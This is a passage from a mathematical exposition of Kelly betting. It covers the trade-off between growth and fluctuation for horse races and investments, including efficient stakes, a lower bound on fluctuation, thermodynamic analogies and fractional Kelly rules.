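So in every two-horse race, a given small reduction in s from its value at the growth-optimal bet lowers g by about the same amount, whatever the probabilities and the odds. On the coin with p = 0.75, a risk weight of 0.1 lowers the stake from 0.50 of capital to about 0.41. This reduces s by 0.095 and g by 0.0047, close to the 0.0045 that the formula gives for g.

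The same rule holds for any number of horses. Growth falls short of Kelly's by the divergence D(p|b). Suppose the gambler adjusts Kelly's stakes slightly, to

bₓ = pₓ(1 + ηₓ)

where the adjustments ηₓ average to zero under the probabilities p, so that the stakes still sum to one. For small adjustments ln(1 + η) ≈ η − η²/2, and the growth given up is

D(p|b) = −Σ pₓ ln(1 + ηₓ) ≈ ½ Var[η]

The linear term has vanished, because the adjustments average to zero. In s a linear term survives. The logarithm of the one-round factor changes from ln(pₓ/rₓ) to about ln(pₓ/rₓ) + ηₓ, and adding a small quantity to a random variable changes its standard deviation by

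change in s ≈ ρ · √Var[η]

where ρ is the correlation between η and ln(p/r). The gambler gets the largest reduction for a given cost by making the correlation −1, which means cutting the stakes on horses whose wins raise log capital by more than the average and raising the others. Then the reduction in s equals √Var[η], and the growth given up is again half its square. The argument needs s to be above zero at Kelly's point, which fails only if the odds match the true probabilities and there is nothing to gain from betting.

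A race with three horses illustrates the rule. Let the horses' chances of winning be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the inverse odds 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Kelly's stakes give g ≈ 0.117 and s ≈ 0.461. Changing the stakes to 0.478, 0.304 and 0.218 lowers g by 1.1% and s by 11%, almost the same trade-off as in the two-horse example.

Dinis and colleagues conclude that a gambler who sacrifices a little growth near Kelly's point can lower the fluctuations significantly, and Lacoste and colleagues call this "an important lesson for gamblers and investors". In the example, the formula shows that removing a tenth of the fluctuation lowers growth by less than 1%, but removing half lowers it by about 23%. The vertical slope at Kelly's point explains why the first reductions sacrifice so little growth, but it doesn't determine how much larger ones sacrifice.

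It also makes Kelly's point an unusual member of the front. Emmerich and Deutz call a point "properly efficient" if the trade-off there is bounded, meaning that giving up one unit on one goal gains only a limited amount on the other. Kelly's point is not properly efficient, and it is not optimal for any risk weight above zero. Even a very small weight moves the optimum slightly towards the risk-free stake. With a = 0.01, the stake on the outsider rises from 0.200 to 0.204. Hakobyan and Lototsky prove a matching result for a penalty on the variance, in a model where the gambler stakes a fraction of capital on one favourable bet. Under mild conditions on the distribution of returns, the fraction that maximises g − γ·v is strictly below Kelly's for every γ above zero.

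### Past Kelly's point

With two horses the gambler chooses a single number, b, so all the available strategies lie on one curve in the plane of g and s. Kelly's strategy divides the profitable part of this curve into two branches. Dinis and colleagues call the lower branch, between Kelly's stake and the risk-free stake, the trade-off branch. The upper branch, on the other side of Kelly's stake, is the non-trade-off branch, where every strategy has less growth and more fluctuation than Kelly's.

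The upper branch corresponds to the minus sign in the solution. In the example this gives b = 0.2 − 0.4a, which puts less than 0.2 on the outsider and more than 0.8 on the favourite. Dinis and colleagues present both signs as maximising g − a·s, but if p < r only the plus sign does. The minus sign maximises g + a·s, the objective of a gambler who enjoys fluctuation and will accept lower growth to get more of it. Dinis and colleagues use this objective themselves when they trace the upper branch numerically.

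| Stake on outsider, b | Mean growth rate, g | Standard deviation, s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Kelly) | 0.0915 | 0.392 |
| 0.18 | 0.0902 | 0.444 |
| 0.15 | 0.0825 | 0.532 |
| 0.10 | 0.0471 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | −0.0483 | 1.016 |

Stakes of 0.18 and 0.22 are equally far from Kelly's and reduce growth by nearly the same amount, 1.4% and 1.3%, but staking 0.18 raises fluctuation by 13%, while staking 0.22 lowers it by 12%. The excess fluctuation is much larger at stakes further below Kelly's. A gambler who stakes 0.10 on the outsider could get the same growth rate with less than a sixth of the fluctuation by staking about 0.33. The crossover time at b = 0.10 is about 230 races, compared with 18 for Kelly. At b ≈ 0.07 the growth rate is zero, which the gambler could get with no fluctuation.

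Such stakes can still look attractive for a while. At b = 0.10, each win by the favourite multiplies capital by 1.5, compared with 1.33 for Kelly's stakes. The favourite wins five races in a row about a third of the time, and this gambler then has 7.6 times the starting sum, while the Kelly gambler has 4.2 times. But one win by the outsider leaves a quarter of the capital instead of half. The mean factor per race is still higher, 1.25 against 1.17, so Markowitz's criterion would not rule out the larger bet on the favourite.

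The same conclusion holds for single bets well beyond the two-outcome case. Hakobyan and Lototsky prove that g is a concave function of the fraction staked, so g falls steadily past Kelly's fraction and every larger fraction is dominated.

The curve continues past the risk-free stake, where the gambler puts more than 0.4 of capital on the outsider, the horse with the poor odds. At b = 0.5 the growth rate is −0.101 and s is 0.162. As the stake on the outsider approaches the whole of capital, g falls without limit and s grows to about half the magnitude of g. Dinis and colleagues call these strategies "catastrophic". In their plots, this part of the curve meets the trade-off branch at the risk-free point, and it contains the least fluctuation for each negative growth rate. None of it belongs to the Pareto front, because the risk-free stakes offer more growth and no fluctuation.

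## The front for any number of outcomes

With three or more horses, the possible strategies fill a region instead of lying on a single curve, and only the region's edge is of interest. Cavallero (2023), in *Optimal growth in an uncertain environment*, shows this by drawing stakes at random. The random strategies all land on the curve in a two-horse race, but in a three-horse race they land above the front, with more fluctuation than necessary for their growth.

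Three horses in a race have win probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and inverse odds of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Stakes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give a mean growth rate g of 0.076 with a standard deviation s of 0.44. Other stakes give the same g with an s of about 0.18.

### The condition for efficient stakes

Write Wₓ = ln(bₓ/rₓ) for the growth of log capital when horse x wins. To find the stakes with the least variance for their growth, the gambler maximises g − γ·v and keeps the stakes summing to one. A little more money on horse x changes the two quantities at the rates

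∂g/∂bₓ = pₓ/bₓ and ∂v/∂bₓ = 2pₓ(Wₓ − g)/bₓ

At the best stakes, the combined rate ∂g/∂bₓ − γ·∂v/∂bₓ must be the same number λ for every horse, because otherwise the gambler could gain by moving money from one horse to another. Multiplying by bₓ gives

pₓ[1 − 2γ(Wₓ − g)] = λbₓ

Summing over the horses makes the left side 1, since the deviations Wₓ − g average to zero, and makes the right side λ. So λ = 1. With μ = 1/(2γ), the condition becomes

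ln(bₓ/rₓ) + μ(bₓ/pₓ − 1) = g for every horse x

The slope of v against g along the front is 1/γ, so μ is half the slope. The slope is infinite at Kelly's stakes, where b = p, and zero at the risk-free stakes, where b = r.

The condition can be written as Wₓ − g = μ(1 − bₓ/pₓ). Everywhere on the front, the bettor therefore stakes less than pₓ on horses with an above-average Wₓ and more on the others, just as for small steps away from Kelly.

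Solving it takes little work even with many horses. For a given μ and a trial value of g, each horse has its own equation in one unknown, and the left side rises with bₓ, so there is exactly one solution. The gambler then adjusts g until the stakes sum to one. There is only one such g, so each μ above zero gives one point of the front. For the three-horse race the results are:

| μ | Stakes | Risk weight, a | Growth rate, g | Standard deviation, s |
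|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (Kelly) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.31, 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.110 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.091 | 0.239 |
| 0.3 | 0.35, 0.31, 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.052 | 0.115 |
| 0 (risk-free) | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.53 or more | 0 | 0 |

The second horse's inverse odds equal its chance of winning, so the Kelly stake and the risk-free stake on it are both 0.30. Between those two strategies, the efficient stake is higher, at about 0.31, because a win by this horse leaves capital almost unchanged. That is a below-average result, so betting slightly more on this horse narrows the spread of results. The efficient stakes therefore do not run in a straight line from p to r.

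### Why the front is convex

The condition gives the risk weight a directly. Taking the standard deviation of both sides of Wₓ − g = μ(1 − bₓ/pₓ) gives s = μ · SD[b/p]. The slope of s against g is μ/s, and on the front this slope is also 1/a. Hence

a = SD[b/p]

The front is convex if this number falls steadily on the way from the risk-free stakes to Kelly's. To check, let uₓ = bₓ/pₓ, whose mean under p is always 1, and differentiate the condition with respect to μ:

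duₓ/dμ = wₓ(m − uₓ), with wₓ = uₓ/(1 + μuₓ) and m = 1 + dg/dμ

The weights wₓ are positive and m is the same for all horses. Since the mean of u stays at 1, the terms pₓwₓ(m − uₓ) must sum to zero. The mean square of u then changes at the rate

−2 Σ pₓwₓ(uₓ − m)²

which is negative until all the uₓ are equal, and that happens only at b = p. So a falls all the way along, and the slope 1/a rises. Every point strictly between the two ends is the best choice for exactly one value of a, as in the two-horse race. Dinis and colleagues also prove that no abrupt change of strategy occurs between the two ends.

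### A floor under the fluctuations

At the risk-free end, b/p becomes r/p. Call this ratio q, so that qₓ = rₓ/pₓ, and call its standard deviation σ_q. It measures how far the odds are from the true chances, without reference to the stakes. For any stakes at fair odds,

s ≥ g/σ_q

Lacoste and colleagues state this inequality without a proof, but the proof is short. The mean of q is Σ pₓ(rₓ/pₓ) = Σ rₓ = 1. The covariance of W and q is therefore

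Cov(W, q) = Σ rₓ ln(bₓ/rₓ) − g = −D(r|b) − g

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. According to the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so

s·σ_q ≥ g + D(r|b)

D(r|b) is never negative, and dropping it leaves the bound.

The proof also shows when the bound is tight. The Cauchy-Schwarz step is an equality if W is a linear function of q, which always holds with two horses because a line passes through any two points. Dropping D(r|b) loosens the bound unless b = r, where s and g are both zero. So no bet with positive growth reaches the bound, but small efficient bets come close. In the three-horse race, σ_q is 0.529. At μ = 0.3 the bound is 0.099 and s is 0.115, while for Kelly's stakes the bound is 0.221 and s is 0.461.

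In Cavallero's three-horse race, the chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the inverse odds are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so the bookmaker badly overrates the first horse. Kelly's stakes have g = 0.82 and s = 0.95. With σ_q = 2.0, the lower bound on s is 0.41. Keeping the term D(r|b) raises the bound to 0.93, so dropping that term causes most of the gap between the bound and s.

Squaring and rearranging the bound shows that the crossover time (s/g)², after which the trend in log capital outweighs its fluctuations, is at least 1/σ_q² rounds. This lower bound is 3 rounds for the coin that wins three times in four at even money, and 4 rounds for the two-horse race with p = 0.2 and r = 0.4.

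### The identity behind Kelly's growth rate

The inequality resembles results in the thermodynamics of small systems, where heat and work vary noticeably between runs of an experiment. One such result, the Jarzynski equality, applies when an experimenter drives a system out of equilibrium. The average of e^(−work/kT) over many runs, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, depends only on the change in the system's free energy, not on how violently the experimenter drives it.

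Kelly's gambler has a counterpart. For Kelly's stakes at fair odds W = ln(pₓ/rₓ), and so

⟨e^(−W)⟩ = Σ pₓ(rₓ/pₓ) = Σ rₓ = 1

where the angle brackets denote an average over outcomes. Hirono and Hidaka derive a more general form that holds for any stakes: the average of e^(W − W*) is 1, where W* is the growth under Kelly's stakes. They credit the form for independent rounds to Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, and extend it to games in which past results affect later ones. This gives a second proof that Kelly's stakes grow fastest: because the exponential function is convex, the average of W − W* cannot exceed zero. Physicists derive the second law of thermodynamics from the Jarzynski equality by the same step.

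The identity also ties Kelly's variance to Kelly's growth. If W is small, the logarithm of ⟨e^(−W)⟩ is approximately −g + v/2, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero,

v ≈ 2g

In the three-horse race v is 0.213, close to 2g, which is 0.234. When the odds are close to the true chances, σ_q² is also about 2g, so s is about σ_q and the bound g/σ_q is about half of σ_q. Growth under Kelly's stakes then fluctuates about twice as much as the bound requires.

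Hirono and Hidaka suggest using the identity to catch cheats. If a casino knows the public chances p and records a customer's stakes b, the average of b/p over many races should be close to 1 for a customer without private information. A customer who has private information and uses it well averages above 1. For example, if Kelly's private wire correctly names the winner of an even game three times in four, the Kelly gambler puts 0.75 on the horse named and averages 1.25.

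### Uncertainty relations

The closer relative of the bound on s is the thermodynamic uncertainty relation, which *Stochastic Calculus Approach to Thermodynamics of Jump Processes* (2025) traces to Andre Barato and Udo Seifert. It concerns a current, such as the net number of steps a molecular motor takes in a minute. In its simplest form it reads

(mean of the current)²/(variance of the current) ≤ ½ · (entropy production)

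so a steadier current costs more dissipated energy. The gambler's version is g²/v ≤ σ_q². Growth takes the place of the current, and the gap between the odds and the true chances takes the place of the entropy production.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Universal Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation in Non-Equilibrium Dynamics*, derive a general inequality that covers both. Let P be the true probabilities, Q any reference probabilities that are positive for the same outcomes, and f any quantity that depends on the outcome. Then

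Var[f] ≥ (⟨f⟩_Q − ⟨f⟩_P)²/(⟨(Q/P)²⟩_P − 1)

They too use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With P = p, Q = r and f = W, it becomes the bound s·σ_q ≥ g + D(r|b). In physics the usual reference Q is the same process run backwards in time. In finance Q is a set of probabilities under which every investment earns the riskless rate on average. The inverse odds r are such a set in the horse race, where the riskless rate is zero.

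With that choice, Ziyin and Ueda derive a cap on the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of its return. The cap has the same form as the Hansen-Jagannathan bound, a standard result in finance. In the horse race, the Sharpe ratio of the one-round factor b/r is at most σ_q.

Lacoste and colleagues somewhat overstate Ziyin and Ueda's work when they write that the two derived a similar bound for the Black-Scholes and Heston models of share prices. Ziyin and Ueda name these models as examples of price movements to which their inequality applies, but don't derive a separate bound for either.

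For Black-Scholes the calculation is easy. The share price follows geometric Brownian motion with average return m and volatility σ, and the riskless rate is r_f. Let θ = (m − r_f)/σ. Over a time T the average of (Q/P)² is e^(θ²T), so the Sharpe ratio over that time is at most √(e^(θ²T) − 1). In terms of growth, an investor who keeps a fraction f of capital in shares has a growth rate above the riskless rate of

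g = fσθ − f²σ²/2, with s = fσ

and hence s ≥ g/θ, with θ in the place of σ_q. Peters's stock-market figures (a 10% average return, a 5% riskless rate and 18% volatility) give θ ≈ 0.28. The growth above the riskless rate then needs at least 13 years to outweigh its fluctuations, and 28 years for an investor who holds only shares and does not borrow. Peters's own figure of 4.6 years is much shorter because it counts the riskless interest as growth.

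In the Heston model, volatility fluctuates at random, so more than one Q is consistent with the prices. Each Q with finite ⟨(Q/P)²⟩ gives a valid bound, but the value of the bound depends on how much compensation the modeller assumes investors require for bearing changes in volatility.

*Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) links Kelly gambling to an engine that extracts work using information about a particle's position, but stresses that the two can't be translated term by term. Work adds up from one cycle to the next, whereas capital multiplies, and this changes both the right objective and the best way to run the engine.

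Variance is not the only way to measure the trade-off, either. *A resource theory of gambling* derives the stakes that best secure a target growth rate over a limited number of rounds, and expresses the trade-off through Rényi divergences. These are a family of measures of the distance between two sets of probabilities,

D_α(p|q) = ln(Σ pₓ^α · qₓ^(1−α))/(α − 1)

which includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the limit α → 1. The gambler's aversion to risk determines the order α. The variance approach touches this family at one point, because σ_q² = e^(D₂(r|p)) − 1, and so the floor under the fluctuations is itself a Rényi divergence of order 2 in another form.

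### The threshold, and why it depends on the penalty

The bound settles what a very cautious gambler should do. For the objective g − a·s it gives

g − a·s ≤ (σ_q − a)·s − D(r|b)

If a is at least σ_q, the right side is negative for every strategy except the risk-free stakes, which score zero. The best strategy is then not to gamble, however favourable the odds. If a is below σ_q, the convex front contains a point with slope 1/a, and that point scores above zero. The threshold σ_q is 0.5 in the two-horse race with p = 0.2 and r = 0.4, and 0.53 in the three-horse race.

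Dinis and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, in which a substance changes state abruptly at a particular temperature. They took the idea from research on driven systems. *Phase transition in protocols minimizing work fluctuations* (2017) looks for protocols that keep both the average work and its spread low. For a particle in a harmonic trap, the best protocols form one smooth family, but for a quantum dot (a tiny trap for electrons) they fall into two distinct types. The protocols between these types on the Pareto front mix the two in steadily changing proportions, like liquid and gas in boiling water. *Optimizing the Energetics of the Finite-time Driving of Field Theories* (2024) also combines the average work with its standard deviation and finds a similar abrupt transition.

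Under g − a·s, the stakes in the horse race move continuously to r as a rises, then stay there. Dinis and colleagues describe a coexistence of a risky and a risk-free optimum, but here the two never coexist. The change is less like boiling than like a magnet that gradually loses its magnetism as it warms and has none left above a critical temperature.

The threshold also disappears if the gambler penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation. For two horses let

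L(b) = ln(b/r) − ln((1 − b)/(1 − r))

so that v = k²L², with k = √(p(1 − p)). Then dv/db = 2k²L/(b(1 − b)), and dg/db = (p − b)/(b(1 − b)) as before. Setting the derivative of g − γ·v to zero gives

p − b = 2γk²·L(b)

At b = r the right side is zero and the left side is not, so the risk-free stake is never the solution. Close to r, L is approximately (b − r)/(r(1 − r)), which gives

b − r ≈ (p − r)/(1 + 2γk²/(r(1 − r)))

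The gap shrinks as γ grows but never closes. For p = 0.2 and r = 0.4 the two penalties reach the same stakes at these weights:

| Stake on outsider, b | Weight on s, a | Weight on v, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 2.2 |
| 0.39 | 0.475 | 14 |
| 0.399 | 0.4975 | 149 |
| 0.40 (risk-free) | 0.5 or more | none |

The reason is the same for any number of horses. Near the risk-free stakes g is at most about σ_q·s, so the best growth and the penalty a·s are both proportional to s, and the one with the larger coefficient is larger however small the bet. The penalty γ·v is proportional to s², so it is less than the best growth when the bet is small enough.

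So the threshold comes from how the gambler penalizes fluctuation. The front is the same set of strategies under both penalties, and a gambler who picks a point on it faces no threshold. The threshold does matter to a gambler who sets a = 1/√n for n races, because that gambler should stay out unless n exceeds 1/σ_q².

### The rest of the border

The region of possible strategies has no end on the side of negative growth, because log capital can fall as fast as the gambler likes. Suppose the growth rate is very negative. Some stakes must then be close to zero, but not all of them, since they sum to one. For a given average loss, the fluctuation is smallest if every horse but one brings about the same large loss. If horse i is the exception, s is approximately

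|g| · √(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

which is lowest for the horse least likely to win. So the lower edge of the region leads towards staking everything on that horse. The fluctuation is low there because the gambler loses nearly all the money in nearly every race. The upper edge leads towards staking nothing on the same horse, and there the ratio of s to |g| is √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ). If the least likely horse wins one race in five, the region far out lies between s = |g|/2 and s = 2|g|.

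The lower edge starts from the risk-free point with a slope of 1/σ_q and becomes flatter further out. In the two-horse race all of it is concave, so maximising a weighted sum of g and s finds none of its interior points. Suppose someone wants a negative growth rate with little fluctuation and maximises −g − a·s, with p = 0.2 and r = 0.4. For a above 2, the answer is the risk-free stake. For a below 2, it is to stake ever closer to the whole of capital on the outsider. The comparison with boiling fits here, because the solution jumps from one end of the edge to the other and no weight picks out a point in between.

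To trace such a stretch, a programmer can fix a target growth rate g₀ and minimise s among the strategies that reach it, for example by minimising

s + K(g − g₀)²

with a large constant K, and then repeat this for other targets. The points found still satisfy the condition ln(bₓ/rₓ) + μ(bₓ/pₓ − 1) = g, but μ is now negative. The left side no longer rises steadily with bₓ, and each horse's equation can have two solutions, so the simple method that works on the front no longer guarantees a unique answer.

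### Correlated races

Dinis and colleagues extend the trade-off to races in which each horse's chance of winning depends on the previous winner. Let p(x|y) be the chance that horse x wins if horse y won the previous race, and let the odds and the stakes also depend on y.

For the variance of a single round, most of the argument carries over. The stakes must sum to one after each possible winner y, which adds one constant κ for each y to the condition for efficient stakes:

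ln(b(x|y)/r(x|y)) + μ(κ_y · b(x|y)/p(x|y) − 1) = g

Here κ_y = 1 − (g_y − g)/μ, and g_y is the mean growth in races that follow a win by y. The ratio q = r(x|y)/p(x|y) has mean 1 after every y, so the proof of the bound works as before.

The bound fails for the long-run variance, which includes the covariances between rounds. One example is the coin with a one-step memory, which wins with probability 17/24 after a win and 7/8 after a loss. At even money σ_q is 0.692. A gambler who stakes a tenth of Kelly's amounts bets about 0.042 of capital after a win and 0.075 after a loss. The growth rate is then 0.0258, so the bound is 0.037. The standard deviation of a single round is 0.044, which is above the bound, but the long-run standard deviation per round is only 0.028.

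The gambler can beat the bound because the swings on this coin partly cancel from one round to the next, and the proof compares W only with the q of the same round.

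## Fractional Kelly betting and the price of lower variance

With three or more horses, the gambler has to find the efficient stakes numerically. Most practitioners use a simpler rule called fractional Kelly betting, in which the gambler puts a fraction c of the Kelly bet at risk and keeps the rest safe. On an even-money coin the stake becomes f = c(2p − 1). In a horse race at fair odds, the stakes become

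b = c·p + (1 − c)·r

since r is the safe holding. With c = 1/2, known as half Kelly, a gambler with the coin that wins three times in four stakes a quarter of capital instead of half.

### A single bet

When a gambler has one favourable bet and chooses only the fraction f to stake, every fraction from zero to Kelly's lies on the Pareto front, meaning that no other stake gives more growth without more variance. The variance v always rises with f. In Hakobyan and Lototsky's proof, half the derivative dv/df is the covariance of ln(1 + fx) and x/(1 + fx), where x is the return on the bet. Both quantities increase with x, so their covariance is positive. The mean growth rate g also rises with f until Kelly's fraction, so up to that point a smaller stake has less growth and less variance than a larger one.

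The gambler can choose among them by capping the variance at some level v₀ and maximising g, or by maximising g − γ·v. Under a cap the gambler raises the stake until v reaches v₀. Hakobyan and Lototsky point out that the penalised objective is the Lagrangian of the capped problem, the standard device for turning a limit into a price. If the cap leads to the stake f₀, the matching risk weight is

γ = g′(f₀)/v′(f₀)

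For the coin with p = 0.75, capping v at 0.1 gives a stake of 0.35, and so does a risk weight γ of about 0.27. Each γ gives exactly one optimal stake, because g is concave in the stake and the coin's v is convex.

The two methods can lead to quite different stakes on a heavy-tailed bet. On Hakobyan and Lototsky's bet with an infinite mean return, the gambler stakes about 0.16 of capital with γ = 0.2 and nothing with γ = 1 or more. For small stakes on this bet, g and v both shrink in proportion to √f, so a large enough γ makes the variance penalty exceed the growth even at very small stakes. A gambler who uses a cap instead always bets something, however low the cap is.

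For the coin, setting the derivative of g − γ·v to zero gives

2p − 1 − f = 4γp(1 − p) · ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))

With p = 0.75 and γ = 1, the solution is f ≈ 0.20. At that stake the growth rate g is about 0.081, compared with 0.131 for Kelly, and its variance v is about 0.031, compared with 0.226. The smaller stake therefore cuts growth by 38% and variance by 86%. Hakobyan and Lototsky describe the stake as nearly 30% below Kelly's and the growth as about 30% lower, but their figures give cuts of 60% and 38%.

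### The c(2 − c) rule

The trade-off has a simple form in continuous time, where g is fμ − f²σ²/2 and v is f²σ². Here μ and g are both measured above the riskless rate. Growth is highest at f = μ/σ², where g = μ²/(2σ²) and v = μ²/σ². Putting f = c·μ/σ² into both formulas gives

g = c(2 − c) · μ²/(2σ²) and v = c² · μ²/σ²

An investor who bets a fraction c of the full Kelly stake keeps c(2 − c) of the maximum growth and c² of the variance. Half Kelly keeps 75% of the growth with 25% of the variance.

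The risk weight determines the fraction. Maximising g − γ·v gives

f = (μ/σ²)/(1 + 2γ), so c = 1/(1 + 2γ)

Half Kelly corresponds to γ = 1/2. (In this model the same fraction also maximises expected power utility with λ = −2γ.)

The table compares the rule with exact results for the coin that wins three times in four:

| Fraction of Kelly, c | Risk weight, γ, in continuous time | Growth kept, c(2 − c) | Variance kept, c² | Growth kept on the coin | Variance kept on the coin |
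|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 94% | 56% | 93% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 73% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 44% | 6% | 42% | 5% |

In Peters's stock-market example, half Kelly means holding 77% of capital in shares instead of borrowing to hold 1.54 times capital. Growth above the riskless rate falls from 3.9% to 2.9% a year, and its standard deviation falls from 28% to 14%. At a fraction c of the Kelly stake, this extra growth takes 1/(2 − c)² as long to outweigh its fluctuations as it does at full Kelly, or 4/9 as long at half Kelly.

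When the gambler's edge is small, half Kelly keeps about three quarters of full Kelly's growth rate and a quarter of its variance. On a coin that wins 55% of the time, it keeps 74.9% of the growth and 24.9% of the variance. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) compares the Kelly stake on a single bet with μ/σ², which economists call the Merton rule. It finds that the two nearly agree for small edges, while for large ones the Kelly stake approaches the whole of capital.

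With a very large edge, the rule overstates the growth that half Kelly keeps. Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* describes the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai's investment in Stewart Enterprises. Over two years it would at least double with probability 0.80, break even with probability 0.19 and lose everything with probability 0.01. If "at least double" means exactly double, the Kelly stake is 97.5% of wealth, whereas Pabrai invested 10%. Half Kelly is 48.8% (the chapter misprints it as 38.75%) and keeps only 61% of the growth, with 14% of the variance.

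### What it costs to miss Kelly's stake

In continuous time, a fraction c loses a share 1 − c(2 − c) = (1 − c)² of the maximum growth. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* contains the general version for any number of assets, with returns and volatilities that may change over time. An investor's exposure is the volatility that their portfolio takes on from each source of randomness in the market. The growth lost at any moment is half the squared distance between the investor's exposure and Kelly's:

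growth lost = ½ · |θ − exposure|²

where θ is Kelly's exposure, which for a single asset is μ/σ. Only the distance matters, so an investor who holds one and a half times the Kelly portfolio loses as much growth as one who holds half of it. The larger portfolio has nine times the variance.

The same work also considers an investor who believes that shares earn only half their true excess return over the riskless rate. This investor would regard half Kelly as the full Kelly bet. If returns and volatilities are constant, they expect to beat the true Kelly portfolio by exactly as much as they will actually fall behind it, which is about 1% a year in the stock-market example.

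Correcting the belief through experience would take a long time. The Kelly investor's lead in log capital over the half-Kelly investor grows by 0.0096 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.139, so the expected lead takes about 207 years to exceed its standard deviation.

The stake that maximises median final capital over a short horizon can be larger than the Kelly stake. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* finds the stakes that maximise this median after a fixed number of rounds. In its example, a coin that wins with probability 0.6 is tossed three times at even money. The Kelly stake is 0.2 of capital, but a stake of 1/3 gives the highest median. This is because the median result is two wins in three tosses, and 1/3 is the Kelly stake for a coin that wins with probability 2/3.

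The larger stake raises the median only slightly, to 1.185 times the starting sum, compared with 1.152 for Kelly's stake. It has about half the mean growth rate, 0.010 instead of 0.020, and nearly three times the variance. Judged by g and v it is a bad bet, but a gambler who plays three rounds and cares only about the median should make it.

### When fractional Kelly is exactly efficient

With several bets to choose from, the gambler has to decide how to divide the money as well as how much to risk. Fractional Kelly keeps Kelly's division and changes only the amount. This is the best method when prices follow geometric Brownian motion and the investor rebalances continuously, a case that Brockwell works out. Let k be the list of fractions of capital in each asset, m the list of their average returns above the riskless rate, and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances. Then

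g = k·m − ½ kᵀΣk and v = kᵀΣk

and g − γ·v is highest at

k = Σ⁻¹m/(1 + 2γ)

Every efficient portfolio is therefore the Kelly portfolio Σ⁻¹m, scaled down by the same factor as in the one-asset case.

Brockwell applies this to an S&P 500 index fund and a long-term US Treasury bond fund, using tax-adjusted returns and volatilities from 2001 to 2021 and a riskless rate of zero. The Kelly portfolio holds 2.89 times the investor's capital in shares and 3.78 times in bonds, so the investor borrows 5.67 times their capital. It grows about 17% a year, with a standard deviation of 59%. At c = 0.3, the holdings fall to 0.87 and 1.13 times capital, growth to about 9% and the standard deviation to 18%.

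The rule fails when borrowing is limited. Suppose a lender allows total holdings of at most twice the investor's capital. The portfolio with c = 0.3 just fits, so an investor who wants more growth can't scale it up and has to change the mix by swapping bonds for shares. Brockwell's growth-maximising portfolio under this limit has 1.33 times capital in shares and 0.67 times capital in bonds. Its growth is about 9.6% with a standard deviation of 25%, so the last 0.8 percentage points of growth come with a large rise in fluctuation.

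Fractional Kelly is also exactly efficient in a two-horse race at fair odds. Mixing r and p in different proportions produces every stake on the front. If the gambler maximises g − a·s, the right fraction is

c = 1 − a/σ_q

where σ_q is the standard deviation of r/p. In the race with p = 0.2 and r = 0.4, where σ_q is 0.5, a risk weight of 0.25 gives half Kelly.

With three horses the rule usually fails, though often not by much. Take win probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with inverse odds of 1/3 on each horse. For small bets, Dinis and colleagues derive the efficient way to move away from the risk-free stakes. The shift in each stake, as a proportion of r, follows 1 + σ_q² − rₓ/pₓ. Fractional Kelly shifts each stake in proportion to pₓ/rₓ − 1 instead:

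| Small bet | Shift on horse 1 | Shift on horse 2 | Shift on horse 3 | Growth per unit of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.481 | 0.037 | −0.519 | 0.385 |
| Fractional Kelly | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.374 |

The two strategies stake different amounts on the second horse. It wins less often than the odds imply, so the fractional Kelly gambler stakes less than a third of capital on it and loses a little when it wins. The efficient gambler stakes slightly more than a third on it, using money that fractional Kelly would bet on the third horse. A win by the second horse then brings a small gain, which is closer to the average result, so the spread of results is narrower.

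For small bets, fractional Kelly has about 3% more fluctuation than the efficient stakes with the same growth. At half Kelly the excess is less than 1%. The half Kelly stakes of 0.417, 0.317 and 0.267 give growth g = 0.0516 and fluctuation s = 0.1816, while the efficient stakes for the same growth, about 0.413, 0.325 and 0.262, give s = 0.1800. The excess disappears at full Kelly.

The condition for efficient stakes shows exactly when the rule works. On the front, ln(bₓ/rₓ) + μ(bₓ/pₓ − 1) has the same value for every horse, where μ is half the slope of v against g. For fractional Kelly, write u for bₓ/pₓ. The condition then requires

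ln(u/(u − c)) + μu

to be the same for every horse. As u increases, this expression falls and then rises, so it can take the same value for at most two different values of u. Fractional Kelly is therefore efficient only if r/p takes at most two different values among the horses. That always holds with two horses, and also in a larger race if the bookmaker misjudges every horse by one of the same two ratios.

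Fractional Kelly fluctuates more than necessary for its growth rate, and the excess is larger when the odds are further from the true chances. In the race with chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and inverse odds of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, half Kelly has a growth rate of g = 0.593 with a standard deviation of s = 0.416. Moving some money from the other two horses to the second gives the same growth with s = 0.397, so half Kelly has about 5% more fluctuation than necessary. For very small bets the excess is 16%. Few bookmakers would offer odds this far from the true chances.

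A result proved in *Path Portfolio Optimization* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) explains why the gap is usually small. If the expected logarithm is cut off after its second-order term, the Kelly bet is proportional to every Markowitz-efficient portfolio. It equals Markowitz's optimum with a risk aversion of 1, divided by one plus the square of the highest available Sharpe ratio. For very small bets, the efficient direction in the horse race is also Markowitz's, so Kelly's actual stakes differ from that direction only because of the higher-order terms, which matter little when the odds are nearly right. In the race with odds of three for one on every horse, the second-order approximation gives stakes of 0.473, 0.344 and 0.183, compared with Kelly's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

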